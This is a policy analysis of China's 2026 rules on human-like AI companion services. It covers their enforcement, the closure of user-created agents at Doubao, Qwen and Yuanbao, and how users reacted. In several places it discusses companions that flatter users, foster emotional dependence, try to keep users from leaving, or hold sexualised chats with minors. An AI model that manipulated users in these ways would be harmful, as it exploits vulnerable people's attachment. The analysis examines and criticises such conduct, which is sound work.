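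One proposal would add a third protected group, people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems. Providers would collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact when these users register. Providers would also encourage them to name a contact person, and would need that person's consent before offering the user emotional companionship. The user or a guardian could choose the contact person, who would receive warnings and help the user make decisions.

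董 and 汪 say that the contact should not be a barrier to the service, but a refusal would be one if the provider needs the contact's consent. Someone with no friend or relative to name would have no way to get consent. The proposal is also broader than the Civil Code, which limits an adult's capacity based on whether she can fully understand her own conduct, not on whether she has a diagnosis. Under the proposal, a woman with well-controlled depression would need approval to talk to an AI friend, although she can marry and sell her flat without it.

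Screening for mental illness reduces every user's privacy, because a provider has to check all its users to find those who are ill. 董 and 汪 acknowledge both this problem and the risk that an old diagnosis can mislead. They would let users submit medical reports or take the provider's own assessment, and when the two disagreed, the more cautious result would prevail. A user whose doctor says she is well could therefore still face restrictions because of the provider's questionnaire. She could ask for a human review, but she would have to give the provider more of her medical history.

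Views differ more broadly on who is vulnerable. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults become attached to AI more easily because it is always available, endlessly patient and compliant. A lonely 35-year-old can become attached for the same reasons. Xin Yanyan compares the 2025 draft with laws in New York and California and finds that the Chinese approach treats users of artificial intimacy in general as vulnerable, while the American approach treats adults as rational and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. If the relationship itself makes people vulnerable, the rules that cover everyone matter more than sorting users into groups.

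Providers could address much of 董 and 汪's concern without learning anyone's diagnosis if they let every adult switch on the protections that minors get, such as a daily limit, a spending cap or a trusted person who receives alerts. A man who knows his manic episodes end in debt could set the cap while he is well. This would not help someone who does not realise he is ill, so the provider would still have to notice signs of danger in what he writes.

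## How the rules are enforced

Officials can't read millions of private conversations, so the Measures require each provider to examine its own service and report the results. Provincial CAC offices review the reports, app stores check that apps have the right paperwork, and Articles 29 and 30 set out the consequences for providers that break the rules. In 2026, however, authorities took most of their published action against companion apps through campaigns and under older laws, and some of the best-documented cases began with a newspaper's tests.

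### A new app before launch

Under Article 9, a start-up that builds a companion app for adults on a larger company's model must set up internal systems for reviewing its algorithm and the ethics of its technology, managing content, securing its network and data, and responding to emergencies. It must also have moderation tools and staff suited to the service's type, size and users. The article sets no ratio of moderators to users. A start-up with 20,000 users could argue that one part-time moderator is enough, but this would be hard to defend if many users wrote to the app in distress at night.

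Article 10 extends these duties from deployment through upgrades to closure. Safety measures must take effect at the same time as the function they protect, so if the start-up adds voice calls in March, it can't wait until June to add crisis detection for those calls. It must also keep network logs, which inspectors can examine later.

The start-up then has to consider algorithm filing. Article 26 refers to the filing procedure in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and adds a yearly check of the filed documents. It does not clearly extend the duty beyond services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and Latham & Watkins treats filing as a duty only for providers that the older rules already cover. A small app that offers only private chats might therefore be exempt, but it would gain little by refusing to file, because app stores will accept a filing number more readily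 than an argument that the app doesn't need one.

### Ethics review

Ethics review is meant to examine a product's design before its public release. Ten government departments issued trial measures on it in 2026, but lawyers give different dates. Latham & Watkins gives 20 March, while 段 and colleagues give 2 April and say the measures took effect immediately. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao includes AI ethics among three regulatory developments of July 2026.

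July is too late for these measures, because 段 and colleagues described them in a commentary dated 20 April. Zhao may mean a different document. The departments most likely signed the notice on 20 March and published it on 2 April, since Chinese ministries often publish documents some days after signing them. That would explain the two earlier dates and make 2 April the date from which companies had to comply.

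The review covers six subjects: human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. For emotional AI, 段 and colleagues consider wellbeing and controllability the most important. Reviewers should ask whether the algorithm could harm users' mental health or manipulate their emotions in ways the company can't control. Large companies need their own ethics committees and dedicated staff, while small ones can use a local review and service centre.

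Some projects also need a further review by experts, which a government department organises. The list has three entries:

- human-machine fusion systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and apps that can mobilise the public or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

段 and colleagues think human-like AI is quite likely to be on this list and give companion robots as an example of the first entry. The provider of a text-only app could argue that the app is not a "fusion" of human and machine, although it may affect users' emotions just as strongly.

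A company can skip the expert review if it has already gone through a filing or approval process that makes ethics a condition. 段 and colleagues suggest that a companion app's safety assessment and algorithm filing might qualify. The start-up could find it hard to prove that they do, because the Measures do not list ethics as a main subject of the assessment, and the only ground for refusal the filing rules mention is missing documents.

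Zhang Li told the Legal Daily that companies should separately assess any interaction design that might cause dependence or heavy spending, and should avoid advertising claims such as "curing loneliness". An ethics committee is well placed to assess these designs because it can see the design documents and question the engineers. But if its members work for the company, they may hesitate to reject a feature that keeps users online. The robot maker UBTECH told Southern Metropolis Daily that it had set up an ethics committee to oversee its products from research to sale, but its statement included no example of a design the committee had stopped.

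### The safety assessment

Under Article 22, a provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial CAC office when any of the following happens:

- It launches a human-like interaction service or adds such functions to an existing one.
- New technology causes a major change in the service.
- The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- A safety risk may affect national security or the public interest.
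- The CAC and other departments specify another circumstance.

A CAC office at provincial level or above can also order an assessment.

The start-up must submit a report at launch even if it has no users, so the user thresholds do not exempt small services. It must assess the service again when user numbers reach either threshold. The later assessment should be much more informative, because Article 23 covers the number of users, how long they use the service, their ages and their complaints, and a new app has no such data.

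A service that launched before 15 July 2026, has few users and has not changed significantly may go unassessed for a while, because it does not clearly meet any of the first three conditions. The provincial office could order an assessment, but it would first have to know that the service exists.

Article 23 also covers the provider's safeguards, training data, response to users in extreme situations, protection of minors and older people, and correction of major risks. It does not specifically cover whether the companion flatters users, makes them dependent or tries to stop them from leaving. The nearest item is hours of use, which is a poor measure of dependence. But the list ends with a catch-all item for any other matter that deserves attention, so a provincial office could ask a provider to simulate 200 conversations in which the user says goodbye and report how often the companion tried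 to keep the user from leaving.

Providers write their own assessment reports, and Article 22 does not require them to wait for approval. Under Article 27, the provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year and checks the facts. If a provider has not carried out the assessment as required, the office must order a new one by a deadline, and it can inspect the provider's premises if necessary. The article does not cover cases where a complete and honest report describes a harmful AI companion. Officials would then have to rely on their other powers, such as summoning the head of the company.

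### App stores and the testing sandbox

An app store must check a human-like AI app's safety assessment and any required filing before listing it (Article 25). If the app breaks national rules, the store must act, for example by refusing to list it, attaching a warning, suspending it or removing it. In July 2026, the CAC reported that Huawei's store had added a special check of generative AI filings and labels. By September, the CAC had also credited Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo with setting strict entry requirements and retesting samples of listed apps.

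App stores can stop a company that has not completed the required paperwork, but they cannot easily judge how its companion behaves. A tester can notice a missing label within a minute, but would need weeks of conversation to learn whether a character gradually discourages its user from seeing friends. Companions that run only on a website do not go through an app store.

The start-up can also test its product in a sandbox, a controlled environment for trying out new technology. Article 28 directs the CAC and other departments to guide the building of a sandbox platform and encourages providers to join. A company might use it to find out whether a new memory function makes it harder for simulated users to leave. In Economic Information Daily, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute encouraged providers to use the platform for testing and evaluation. But Article 28 does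 not protect them from penalties or let sandbox tests replace the safety assessment. A company that expects bad results may therefore prefer to test privately.

### What the authorities can do

The authorities have the following powers under Articles 29 and 30, according to the Japanese translation:

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Regulatory interview | A relatively large safety risk or a safety incident |
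| Warning or public criticism, with an order to correct | A violation that no law or administrative regulation already covers |
| Suspension of new registrations or related services | May accompany the order to correct |
| Order to stop the service, with an optional fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | The provider refuses to correct the violation, or the case is serious |
| Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan | The violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm |

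In a regulatory interview, officials formally summon a company's head and say what the company must correct. This is faster than imposing a penalty because officials need only find a risk, not prove a violation.

Under Article 30, a provider that promptly corrects a minor violation pays no fine, although Duball writes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the lower fine applies to "simple violations". The final text is stricter on fines than the 2025 draft, which had none of its own, but the amounts are small.

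If the authorities suspended an app's new registrations for three months, its revenue would fall to roughly 85 per cent of its usual level in the first month, 72 per cent in the second and 61 per cent in the third. This estimate assumes that 3 per cent of monthly users pay 30 yuan a month, and that 15 per cent of users leave each month and new users normally replace them.

| | 100,000 monthly users | 1,000,000 monthly users |
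|---|---:|---:|
| Normal monthly revenue | 90,000 yuan | 900,000 yuan |
| Maximum fine if nobody comes to harm | 100,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Loss from three months without new registrations | about 73,000 yuan | about 730,000 yuan |
| Loss from three months without any service | 270,000 yuan | 2,700,000 yuan |

For the larger app, the maximum fine equals about three days' revenue, and suspending registrations costs seven times as much. For the smaller one, the fine exceeds a month's revenue and costs more than the suspension. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest the fines could deter a small developer and would have little effect on a large one.

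Removal from app stores would harm a company about as much as a suspension of registrations if people who already had the app could keep using it. It could do more harm if the company also could not send them updates. The harm from both measures continues after they end, because the app has only 61 per cent of its users left and the company must win back the rest. Article 30 sets no maximum length for an order to stop the service.

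### Enforcement before the Measures

The authorities were already acting against companion apps before they had these powers. In June 2025, the Shanghai CAC office summoned the operator of the companion app Zhumengdao to a regulatory interview.

A more severe case involved Alien Chat, an app that a Shanghai company had built on an overseas AI model. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the app's developer and operator were convicted after it facilitated sexually explicit conversations. The defendants appealed, so the verdict may not be final. The case still shows that developers can be prosecuted even if they use another company's model. Criminal charges also put the people who run an app at risk, whereas the fines in Article 30 fall on the provider and are usually a business expense.

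On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced action against the companion app Maoxiang and two creative tools, CapCut and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI content properly. According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026), the CAC relied on the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI rules and the labelling rules. It told local offices to use interviews, correction orders and warnings, and to hold the responsible staff to account. The article does not mention any fine or how Maoxiang's characters interacted with users.

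### A newspaper's tests and what followed

Between late April and early May 2026, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps, including EchoMe, Zhumengdao and Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机). They found that users could often skip minor mode with one tap and that labels on AI content were unclear. The apps' own characters included many half-dressed women, and conversations contained sexual innuendo. Some apps charged users to unlock intimate scenes. When a reporter claimed to be in junior middle school, one character replied that it was never too early for romance.

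EchoMe's case is the most clearly linked to the newspaper's reporting. On 28 May, the CAC office in Yuhang, the Hangzhou district where the company is based, told the reporters that it had seen their article and had pushed EchoMe to withdraw the app and fix it. The operator said on 1 June that the next version would send users under 18 to a mode for minors and require adults to verify their real names. EchoMe was still missing from app stores on 21 July.

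Zhumengdao stayed in operation and began requiring users over 18 to verify their identities. On 26 June, the Shanghai CAC office said it was strengthening its guidance to local human-like services. Zhumengdao announced on 13 July that it was improving its protection of minors, content review and AI labels. The next day, an official in Shanghai told the newspaper that the office had passed the reported problems to the department responsible for AI. This account does not mention a penalty.

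The failings in spring raise doubts about whether Zhumengdao's 2025 interview with officials had a lasting effect. The newspaper described the failings as widespread among the apps it tested, without listing every fault for each app, so its report does not prove that Zhumengdao had returned to its old practices. But the company was still adding basic age checks a year after officials summoned its head.

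MoMood stopped operating on 21 May to make corrections. When reporters tried it on 14 July, it asked users whether they were over 18 and required minors to give a guardian's details. The newspaper does not report that officials ordered the closure, so the company may have acted because of the coming rules, the press coverage or pressure that never became public.

After the Measures took effect on 15 July, Southern Metropolis Daily found that the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji had introduced real-name checks but still offered many sexualised characters. One was a 16-year-old girl, and one storyline involved a romance with the user's younger sister. A company can add an identity check in a single update, but to remove sexualised characters it has to review thousands of characters and perhaps lose the users who came for the sexualised ones.

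People's Daily Overseas Edition reported in August that EVE and MoMood also asked adults for an emergency contact's phone number during identity checks. This helps a provider reach someone in a crisis, but does not change how an AI companion responds when a user wants to leave.

Press exposure looks powerful in these cases, although the newspaper had good reason to highlight its own influence. Its reporters posed as users to see how the characters replied, which a review of documents can't show. They also chose what to publish, so problems that could be shown in a screenshot were more likely to reach officials. But only some enforcement followed press coverage. The CAC acted against Maoxiang before the newspaper published its investigation, and a national campaign against misuse of AI had begun in April.

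### What the campaigns removed

The April campaign, "Clear and Bright: Rectifying AI Application Chaos", was one of the CAC's special campaigns, which are time-limited national enforcement drives. In its first phase, local offices looked for unregistered models, weak content filters, data poisoning and missing labels. The CAC also opened a channel for public complaints about AI.

On 26 June, the Shanghai CAC office announced that it had removed more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. The removals were part of the campaign and came almost three weeks before the Measures took effect, so they can't be a result of the Measures' penalties. An agent can be a single character inside an app, so removing 14,000 agents is a smaller step than removing 14,000 apps.

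The Shanghai figure is also hard to reconcile with the national one. On 6 July, the CAC reported that authorities nationwide had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase, counting websites, apps and agents. If both offices counted in the same way, almost all of the national total came from Shanghai, but they may have grouped the agents differently or covered different periods. Neither announcement explains why the figures are so close, so they should not be added together.

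Tian Feng, who heads a private research institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the Shanghai removals proved that platforms' own checks systematically fell short of the risks of their content. The removals show that platforms had left many prohibited agents online, at least by the officials' standards. But nobody can tell whether the 14,000 agents removed were a large share without knowing how many the officials examined. Tian also thought the burden of checking user-created agents was part of the reason Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao withdrew them.

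The CAC reported on 2 September that in the second phase it had removed more than 5.61 million items, penalised more than 49,000 accounts and acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps. Its examples included distorted versions of classic novels, fake disaster footage, impersonation and disturbing cartoons for children. One example, close to companion apps, involved agents on four platforms whose cover images, descriptions or conversations contained obscenity or other material harmful to minors. Platforms that refused to correct this faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The CAC partly masked their names and did not specify which penalty each received.

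The local office in Zhejiang also examined major platforms one by one and advised each on how to improve its internal controls. Guangdong's office sent correction demands directly to the companies behind several apps. Such interventions may change a product more than a small fine would, but they leave little public evidence of what the company agreed to change.

A separate four-month campaign to protect minors online began on 20 July 2026. The CAC's announcement listed many problems, including AI software that created unsuitable characters and produced suggestive or vulgar content. Southern Metropolis Daily connected this item to its own investigation, and the wording matches its reporters' findings. But the list also included dangerous challenges, e-cigarette sales and fraud, so the investigation can't have been the reason for the whole campaign.

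The second phase of this campaign is more relevant to dependence. Officials were to check how users enter and leave minor modes, and whether those modes contain addictive functions such as tipping and voting. Platforms were also not to use algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, repeating a 2022 ban. The four months ended in November, but the CAC does not appear to have published overall results by early December, so it is unknown whether inspectors found such functions in companion apps or made any company remove them.

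### No published penalty under the Measures

No penalty published by early December 2026 appears to cite the Measures. The months since they took effect may have been too few for a formal case, and local offices do not publicise every warning. Article 30 also makes such citations rare, because it requires the authorities to first use any law or administrative regulation that covers the violation. If an AI companion generates pornography or leaks personal data, officials can punish the provider without using the Measures' own penalties.

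The absence matters more for excessive accommodation and emotional dependence, because no older law deals with them as directly for adults, so a penalty would probably have to cite the Measures. A company that reads the published cases would learn that sexual characters and missing labels put its business at risk, but would find no example of a provider punished for making an adult dependent.

### Why obscenity comes first

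The published cases concern obscenity, labelling and impersonation far more than dependence. On 6 November, the CAC reported that platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts in a drive against AI impersonation of public figures. Some of these accounts had posted emotional messages in a celebrity's voice to attract followers. No published case has involved a companion that exerts similar emotional influence under an invented name.

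Enforcement probably focuses on obscenity more than dependence mainly because obscenity is easier to prove. One screenshot can establish that an app offers a half-dressed 16-year-old character. To show that a companion induces dependence, an inspector needs a series of conversations, a standard for judging them and, on the most natural reading of Article 8(5), evidence of damage to the user's real relationships. Obscenity also has established legal definitions and criminal penalties. In addition, the CAC reports the success of its campaigns in millions of removed items, and persuading one company to stop training its model to prolong sessions would add nothing to that total.

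The campaigns' concern with children has the same effect. Sexual conversation with a minor is obviously wrong, and no provider will defend it in public, but many adults want an affectionate companion and would object if officials called their attachment harmful. In the state magazine Outlook (瞭望) in July, Shi Jia asked for faster removal of vulgar content and for clearer criteria for emotional risks, since algorithms may misjudge a user's distress.

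The exit rule in Article 19 is the easiest place to start enforcing the rules on influence, because an official can open an app, say good night and record the reply. Repeating this 100 times on a new account and 100 times on an account with weeks of chat history would show whether the companion becomes harder to leave as the relationship develops. The provincial offices could run this test on the largest apps during their yearly reviews, without a new standard or access to users' private conversations.

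## What companies withdrew and how users responded

Three of China's largest internet companies closed their user-created agents in the weeks around 15 July 2026, when the Measures took effect. Tencent was the first, closing those in its assistant Yuanbao, and Alibaba and ByteDance later closed those in Qwen and Doubao. The general assistants stayed open, as did the companion apps Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao, with new restrictions. Many people lost a character they had talked to for months or years, although adults could still create a new one in another app.

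### What closed and what stayed open

| Assistant | Notice | Agents closed | Old chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Date unclear | 30 June | Disappeared from the app at closure |
| Doubao | 3 July | 15 July | Open for viewing and saving until 15 October |
| Qwen | 3 or 4 July | 10 July for human-like and user-created agents, 15 July for the rest | No access after closure |

Yuanbao users noticed in June, before the closure date, that popular characters had disappeared, including Xiang Liu from the fantasy romance 长相思, according to *豆包、千问齐宣布：将于7月15日下线智能体功能！元宝已提前行动* (东方财富网, 2026). Tencent advised users to copy or screenshot their conversations before the feature closed.

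On the evening of Friday 3 July, ByteDance announced that it would close Doubao's agent feature on 15 July, as *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (IT之家, 2026) reported that night. The company cited "product function adjustments". On the afternoon of 15 July, Beijing News reporters could still chat with recommended agents in Doubao but could no longer create new ones. The agent tab was gone by evening.

*豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (羊城晚报, Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that Alibaba said in one message that Qwen's human-like and user-created agents would close on 10 July for "upgrades and maintenance", and in another that all agent functions would close on 15 July. The business news outlet Yicai dates Qwen's announcement to 3 July, while *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates it to 4 July. If the earlier closure went ahead as announced, people with a companion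 in Qwen had about a week to save their chats. Beijing Business Today reported that they needed version 6.12.9 of the app or later to export them.

In its notice, Doubao directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance product, where they could create new agents, but it did not promise to transfer the old ones. Maoxiang introduced reminders that appear after two hours of use. Xingye and Zhumengdao also kept running, and their main new limits were aimed at minors. Zhumengdao also promised a better complaints system.

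Doubao also said in its notice that after 15 October it would process agent data under its privacy policy, and that users would no longer be able to view or recover the data in the app, according to *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (第一财经, Yicai, 2026). Beijing Business Today described this as a clear-out, but the notice did not specify whether ByteDance would erase the data, anonymise it or keep some of it. No news report from after the cutoff appears to establish what the company did, so users who wanted their intimate chats erased have no public confirmation that this happened.

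### A notice duty without a number

Article 20 of the Measures requires a provider to give advance notice when it ends a service or, if that is impossible, to publish an announcement promptly. The article sets no minimum notice period, so even twelve hours would literally count as advance notice. It also does not require providers to give users time after the closure to retrieve their data.

The July closures hardly tested this duty. Tencent closed Yuanbao's agents before the Measures took effect, and Alibaba's closure also came before then if it kept to its 10 July date. The other closures came on the day the Measures took effect. A provider could also argue that removing one feature does not end a service when the rest of the app continues, although a user who lost a companion with that feature would see little difference.

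The length of notice matters partly because saving a long chat history takes time. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. At 200 words per screenshot and ten seconds each, saving the whole conversation would take 3,500 screenshots and almost ten hours. A working export button would therefore help more than an extra week of notice, although it would not have given Li the goodbye she said she never had.

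### Did the Measures require the closures?

The companies closed the features themselves, although Fortune's headline for the Associated Press report about Li, *'I still miss him'* (Associated Press, 2026), described Beijing as deleting millions of people's AI boyfriends "overnight". The Measures do not ban AI companions for adults or user-created agents as such. Article 14 forbids virtual partners and relatives only for minors, and Article 3 provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision graded by risk. ByteDance evidently did not think the rules prohibited human-like agents, since people could still create them in Maoxiang and in Coze, its platform for building agents.

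Still, the companies could not have left their services unchanged. From 15 July they had to keep minors from using virtual partners, respond to signs of dependence and, in the circumstances listed in Article 22, assess their services. Article 24 also requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to take measures such as restricting functions or stopping the service. A company that could not meet these duties in time would have had to close the feature, at least temporarily. It remains disputed whether the three companies could have met them less drastically.

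Many observers thought there were too many agents to check. Industry analysts told Yicai that general apps could not review their vast, disorderly collections of user-created characters to the regulator's standard. The economist Zhu Keli made the same point to the Beijing News, and the law professor Zhang Linghan thought platforms had closed the feature to be safe because they could not check every agent. If an app had one million agents and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 350 people working full-time for the three months between when the Measures were published and when they took effect. A reviewer who read only a character's description would also not learn how it behaves after a year of conversation.

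But numbers alone can't explain the pattern. Maoxiang stayed open even though it also hosts user-created characters. Qwen offered many official agents, which Alibaba could presumably have sorted more easily than those its users created. Alibaba distinguished human-like agents from the rest in its notices, but withdrew both kinds.

An AI content safety worker, whom 东方财富网 does not name, said that the new rules required fresh safety assessments and that the large companies took their agents offline because they had not completed them. That would make the closures temporary. But none of the reported notices gave a return date, and Doubao set a deadline after which users could not recover their agents, which suggests that ByteDance did not expect to bring them back soon.

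Tian Feng, the head of a private research institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily that user-created agents exposed platforms to unlimited liability for reviewing them. He argued that for companies already turning to paid productivity tools, the cheapest way to comply was to move this risk out of the main app. Zhu called the closures "risk isolation" and expected future companion products to be separate apps with their own review systems and protection for minors. This accounts for both Doubao's closure and Maoxiang's survival. If an official finds a banned character in a separate companion app, the company can suspend that app without disrupting an assistant that people also use for work.

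Informal pressure from regulators may also have contributed to the closures. 羊城晚报 reports that the Shanghai CAC office briefed nearly 100 major platforms on the Measures before they took effect and pressed companies to verify minors' identities and guard against dependence. No published order required Tencent, ByteDance or Alibaba to close their agents. Stanciuc notes that Chinese state media confirmed the closures were about regulatory compliance, but that could mean the companies were legally required to close the agents, did so as a precaution or were responding to a private request.

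Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too many agents to check | Internal estimates of the review work, or a similar assistant that kept a small, fully reviewed set of companions |
| Unfinished safety assessments | Agents that return soon after the company submits its report |
| Cost and liability | Company calculations that compare the cost of compliance with the value of the feature |
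| A commercial decision made for other reasons | Plans for closure that predate the draft rules, or targets for moving users to a paid product |
| Unpublished official pressure | Records of meetings or instructions from a CAC office |

The closures probably went further than the rules required. All three companies could have tried to keep a smaller set of reviewed companions for verified adults. It is less certain that they could have done this by 15 July, because regulators had not published standards for the graded supervision promised in Article 3. A cautious lawyer might well have advised closing the feature even if the company wanted to keep it.

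### How researchers studied the reaction

Yuan and colleagues' September 2026 study gives the most detailed account of how users responded. It covers discussions on Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, between 10 April and 10 August. The researchers ran 55 searches, pairing each of five terms about the rules and closures with each of 11 terms about AI companionship or particular apps. After excluding videos and unusable records, they had 4,035 posts.

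A version of Alibaba's Qwen model, running on the researchers' own computers, then sorted relevant posts from irrelevant ones. Two of the researchers sorted 200 posts themselves to check the model, and its results matched theirs on 94.5 per cent. Alibaba is one of the companies involved, but this is only a minor concern because the model did no further analysis.

The screening left 1,556 posts. The researchers randomly selected 120 of them, in proportion to how many were posted before, during and after the mid-July closures. They also set limits to ensure a mix of long and short posts and of busy and quiet discussions. By the time they collected the full discussions, 31 of the selected posts were no longer accessible. The remaining 89 had 1,425 usable comments and 2,005 replies.

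One researcher used 59 posts and their discussions to develop 21 codes, or labels for what a contribution was about, such as moving a companion to another platform or blaming the regulations. Two researchers then coded the other 30 independently. Their agreement averaged 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The team drew five themes from the coded material: salvaging relationships, judging whether a companion was still the same, assigning blame, disputing who should govern these relationships, and organising mutual aid and protest.

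This method can show what kinds of reaction occurred and how people justified them, but not how common they were. People who post in public may be more upset, or more technically skilled, than those who stay silent, and some commenters may never have had a companion. Xiaohongshu's users are also mostly young and urban. Fourteen of the 34 selected posts from after the closures had disappeared, compared with 10 of the 56 from before, so the study may miss more of how people adapted. The researchers saw only what users wrote, so they could not establish why a company acted. Their data collection ended two months before Doubao's cutoff.

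### Why a saved chat did not restore the companion

Some users kept their old account and waited for the companion to return, even while trying a replacement. Others moved their companion to a new service by copying its character description, instructions, voice samples, images and chat history, and by asking it to summarise its personality before the closure. They then tested whether the new version remembered them. Still others cancelled subscriptions, said goodbye or started talking to a different character.

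Moving the chat history to a new service may not reproduce the old companion, because a different language model may respond differently to the same instructions. A two-year history may also be too long or expensive to supply with every message, so the new service has to select or summarise parts of it. If it selects badly, the companion replies without the relevant history. One user reported that a transferred companion referred to events that had never happened between them. Another found that a new version still used loving words but no longer felt warm.

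Some users also missed features of the original app, such as a familiar voice or the messages a companion had sent unprompted. One person compared the changed manner of a transferred companion to losing a lover for a second time. But other users reported that conversation flowed naturally after a transfer and that old details survived. One described the character as the anchor, the model as the foundation and shared memories as the substance, and felt that the companion had returned once all three were in place.

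Users therefore judged whether a character was still the same by the whole experience. The Measures guarantee the right to copy chat data, which is only part of what users wanted to keep. A company could also give them a character's settings, but it is unlikely to hand over the model.

Technically skilled users tried to escape this dependence on companies by building their own companions. Many of these companions still ran on a model rented from a company, which could also withdraw it. Running a model at home gives a user more control but takes equipment and skill. When someone recommended this, another user replied that she had no computer. A third person advised saving the records now and rebuilding later.

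### Whom users blamed and what they did

Users disagreed about who was responsible for the withdrawals. Some blamed the Measures and felt platforms had little choice. One compared the companies to examinees who were given too little time to finish a test and then blamed for failing it. Others thought business customers were more profitable, or that ByteDance had removed free agents to push people towards a product that earned more. Many of these explanations are compatible, since a company may finally drop an unprofitable feature when it faces new legal costs.

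The argument centred on Maoxiang. One user reasoned that if the new rules explained Doubao's closure, this more permissive app from the same company should have faced restrictions too. She suspected a commercial motive and called for a boycott. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was designed for role-play, but others doubted that these differences mattered. The comparison is good evidence that the Measures did not ban all such characters, but weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a general assistant and a specialised app carry different legal risks.

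The boycott then divided users. Some called people who moved to Maoxiang "traitors", and some wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to pressure ByteDance. Maoxiang users objected that this would endanger their own companions, which had nothing to do with Doubao's decision. Others warned that infighting would weaken everyone's case. A few argued that people who wanted respect for their own attachments should also respect those of strangers.

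Users also helped each other by sharing export tools and instructions, sorting other users' chat histories and setting up groups to save accounts. They complained to the companies, consumer agencies and the media, and described the loss as a breach of consumer rights or the destruction of digital property. One person who wanted a refund found that the contact channel was gone.

The Beijing News counted 344 complaints about agents on a complaints platform by 15 July. These include ordinary payment disputes, so the total does not measure anger at the closures. One customer complained that an "AI girlfriend" membership did not include the promised unlimited chat. Another complainant, who claimed to be a minor, had paid to unlock a custom companion before the app restricted all its flirtatious characters without warning. The Measures require roughly this restriction for minors, but they do not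 excuse the lack of notice.

### What users proposed, and the case for restrictions

Many users accepted some regulation. Several would have agreed to identity checks or reasonable fees to keep their companions, and people quoted by Yicai made similar suggestions. Others proposed stronger protection for minors, time reminders, limits on particular functions and free choice of relationship roles for adults. If a service closed anyway, users wanted longer notice, complete exports, read-only access to old chats and help moving to another service.

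Identity checks would address the ban on virtual partners for minors but would not show whether an agent makes an adult dependent. Fees could pay for reviewing agents but would also give the company a reason to keep customers attached. Longer notice is easy to justify when a company closes a feature for business reasons but harder when the service endangers people, which may be why Article 20 allows closures without advance notice. The agencies could still set a minimum notice period for ordinary closures, with an exception for urgent ones.

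Yuan and colleagues add that companies should explain which changes they believe the law requires and which they chose themselves. Users could then appeal to whoever made the decision, although some arguments about motives would remain. Doubao's explanation, "product function adjustments", gave users no specific reason that they could challenge.

Some users also objected to the assumption that attachment to an AI is unhealthy. They had turned to AI companions because of loneliness, distress or conflict at home, and feared they would have less support without them. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Phoebe Zhang (2026) cites a woman who said that other people called her melodramatic when she described her misfortunes, and that only AI listened. Zhang wants policymakers to find ways to support people who seek comfort. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are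 Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users felt an "emotional void" after the rules took effect.

Officials could interpret the same grief as evidence for their concern. If losing one app feature can leave a user in tears for days, the company has considerable power over her and may use it to sell her things or keep her online. But people also grieve for friends and pets, so grief does not show that the attachment was harmful. To find out whether it was, researchers would have to follow former users for months and compare their sleep, mood and friendships with those of similar people who kept their AI companions.

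Journalists had also found sexualised characters and modes for minors that were easy to skip, which are reasons for restrictions that do not depend on interpreting grief. User-created agents made such problems harder to control because anybody could design one. In Doubao, users could give an agent a clone of their own voice. Zhu expects the rules to move the industry away from profiting from dependence and towards uses such as care for older people, and considers some short-term pain for users acceptable. In November, China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) also described the Measures as an attempt to balance social benefits against overreliance.

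These arguments support rules on who may use a companion and how it may behave, but they offer little reason to cut adults off from their old conversations. A saved chat can't produce new messages that flatter users or beg them to stay. Doubao gave users three months of access, which shows that a company can close a feature and still leave people time to save what they wrote.

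## What the rules show about the influence the state accepts

Chinese regulators do not object to AI that influences people's feelings. Article 6 of the Measures encourages providers to expand human-like services in four fields: cultural communication, care of young children, company for older people, and support for "special groups", which the article does not define. Services in all four fields depend heavily on emotion. An AI poet in a museum holds visitors' attention if they come to like him. An AI companion might get a four-year-old to brush his teeth by telling him it will be proud of him, or get a widower to take his tablets by asking about them every morning in a voice he enjoys.

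The 2025 draft named only two uses, cultural communication and company for older people, and encouraged expansion only where providers had fully demonstrated that their services were safe and reliable. In the final article, the agencies dropped that condition, added children and special groups, and promised state support for domestic algorithms, software frameworks and chips. They encouraged AI carers for small children in the same text that barred AI partners for teenagers. An AI character may comfort a small child with a parent's consent, but it may not play a relative such as the child's grandmother.

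Article 6 shows that the state must object to something narrower than emotional influence in general, though it provides no money and no exemption from the other duties. Officials, scholars and critics have suggested several purposes for the rules: protecting users from psychological harm, controlling ideas in private conversation, steering AI towards approved uses, and defending family and social ties.

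### Protecting users from psychological harm

The case for this reading has three premises: simulated affection can damage a user's health or judgement, an attached user is poorly able to protect herself, and the company can change the product, so the state should regulate the company.

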